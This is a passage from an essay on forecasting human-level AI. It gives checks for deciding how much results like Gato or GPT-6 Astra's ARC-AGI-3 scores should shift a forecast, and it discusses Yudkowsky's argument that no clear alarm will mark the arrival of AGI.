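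On METR's enlarged test suite, GPT-5 later scored 3.6 hours and o3 scored 2, which is still slightly less than one doubling. Progress then sped up. At the 170-day doubling time Greenblatt expected, the best horizon would have been about 7.5 hours in February 2026, when Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12. His update could still have been reasonable given what he knew in August. But a commenter on his first post had warned against reading too much into an absence. In mid-2022, some people took the lack of a mass-market chatbot as a sign that language models were reaching their limits, and ChatGPT came out that November.

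### Checks to make before updating

Forecasters have to estimate the probability that Gato would have appeared if human-level AI were far away, and some facts about an announcement help them do so.

1. **Had published work already implied the result?** If so, a forecaster should have taken most of it into account already and would be counting the same evidence twice.
2. **Did somebody fix the test beforehand?** Suppose a good result on one test has an 80% chance if AI is near and 20% if it is far. If a developer runs five unrelated tests and publishes the best result, those chances become nearly 100% and 67%. Dan's forecast would then rise from 30% to only 39%, instead of 63%.
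3. **Who chose the examples?** DeepMind hand-picked the conversations it published with Gato, but not the image captions, so the captions are better evidence of what Gato usually did.
4. **Does the result bear on the forecast?** Gato mattered for Johnston's question, but much less for when machines could do every task.
5. **Has anyone repeated it?** An outside test can catch mistakes, and it can show whether the result depended on a particular set-up.

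A result that fails one of these checks can still be true, but it is weaker evidence that human-level AI is near.

### GPT-6 Astra and the two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle-like games without instructions, so a player has to explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, reported two scores for OpenAI's new model in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with a second one, the Provider Adapter.

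A harness is the software around a model that controls its memory and which tools it can use. The standard harness is the same for every model and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's own context management, which carries the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations.

The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises a widely repeated comparison between Astra's 99.9% and the 7.8% of GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. Sol's score came from the standard harness, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7% on that harness. A forecaster who had followed the benchmark should count even less of the gain as news, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had already reached 30.2%.

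The effect of the harness wasn't new either. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described the same two features, which tripled Sol's score. The Next Web also reports that Claude Opus 5 went from scoring 30.2% to clearing every level with a harness built by Nvidia, so a nearly perfect score doesn't require Astra.

The 99.9% score still matters because high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) concerns what machines can do, and a model with good memory software is a machine. Any developer can use the adapter's features. The lower score is therefore better for measuring how much the model itself improved, and the higher one for judging which tasks are now feasible.

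The result does well on the checks for whether the test was set in advance and whether the examples were cherry-picked. Before launching the benchmark, ARC Prize set a human baseline using results from about 500 members of the public who played the games. It tested Astra on games that it doesn't fully publish and reported the scores for all six reasoning settings. With the adapter, the scores ranged only from 96.7% to 99.9%, so it hardly matters that people quoted the best one. With the standard harness, they ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%.

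With the adapter, Astra also needed fewer moves than the median human on 96% of levels. ARC Prize, which knew the test well, had expected people to remain more efficient than AI. The result also bears on Greene's main complaint about Gato, because the games are unfamiliar and come without demonstrations.

ARC Prize nevertheless wrote that it was "not claiming that it is AGI", and it had warned at the benchmark's launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI. Unlike most work, the benchmark's games have fixed rules and definite goals. They also involve no physical tasks, although HLMI includes them.

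Other tests were less striking. According to The Next Web, Astra scored 61 on the general index of Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models, which was the same score as the model it replaced. The firm rebuilt the index with harder tasks a day later, so the tie may partly reflect the limits of the old version. Together, these results justify a larger move than Gato did in forecasts about learning new tasks on a computer, but a much smaller move in forecasts of HLMI.

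### Why people may never agree on a warning

OpenAI and ARC Prize drew different conclusions from the same test. According to The Next Web, OpenAI declared the AGI era because of the model's 99.9% score. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, quotes Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize saying that the model had effectively reached "human parity on the benchmark", but ARC Prize didn't call it AGI.

*There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017) predicted this kind of disagreement. It starts with a 1968 experiment in which researchers let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care responded only 10%. Yudkowsky argues that a fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke, but people leave when it rings because everyone knows that everyone else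 has heard it, so nobody has to worry about looking foolish.

Yudkowsky thinks there will be many signs of AI progress but no clear alarm, because the meaning of each achievement "is always going to be arguable". When a machine does something impressive, AI may have advanced, or the task may have been easier than people thought. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997 with methods that were hard to use for anything else, so he thinks we learned more about chess than about AI from it. The first impressive tasks that machines manage will also tend to be the ones whose difficulty people most overestimated.

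DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, used more general methods, and Yudkowsky took it more seriously. But he couldn't show that it meant AGI was less than ten years away. To do that, he would have had to observe many other Earths and check how long AGI took to arrive after a program like AlphaGo. In terms of Bayes' rule, people can't agree on how likely the achievement was if AGI was still far away.

Forecasters can at least write down their own estimates in advance. Yudkowsky describes asking a panel of leading researchers, who mostly agreed that AGI was very far off, to name the least impressive achievement they were very confident AI would not manage within two years. After a silence, two gave tentative answers. One was a high score on Winograd schemas, the pronoun puzzles that Metaculus later used, and within a few months a new result came unexpectedly close. Without such an answer, a researcher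 can decide after any result that it was to be expected. Greenblatt's 2.75 hours for GPT-5 was a good answer to this kind of question.

Yudkowsky argues convincingly that we shouldn't expect unanimous agreement, but many people can change their minds without it. Between 2022 and 2023, the surveyed researchers' forecast date for HLMI moved thirteen years earlier. One commenter on his essay pointed out that people obey fire alarms partly because they have practised since childhood. Companies or governments could similarly agree in advance what they will do if a model passes a particular test. Astra doesn't show that this would fail, because ARC Prize had never offered its benchmark as a test for AGI.

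The essay also makes Yudkowsky's later complaint about Metaculus harder to defend. He wrote in 2017 that people can rarely confidently predict the timing of a big development more than a year or two ahead, and that most signs of it are clear only in hindsight. If so, careful forecasters will disagree about what each new system means, and some will revise their forecasts later than others without having made a mistake.
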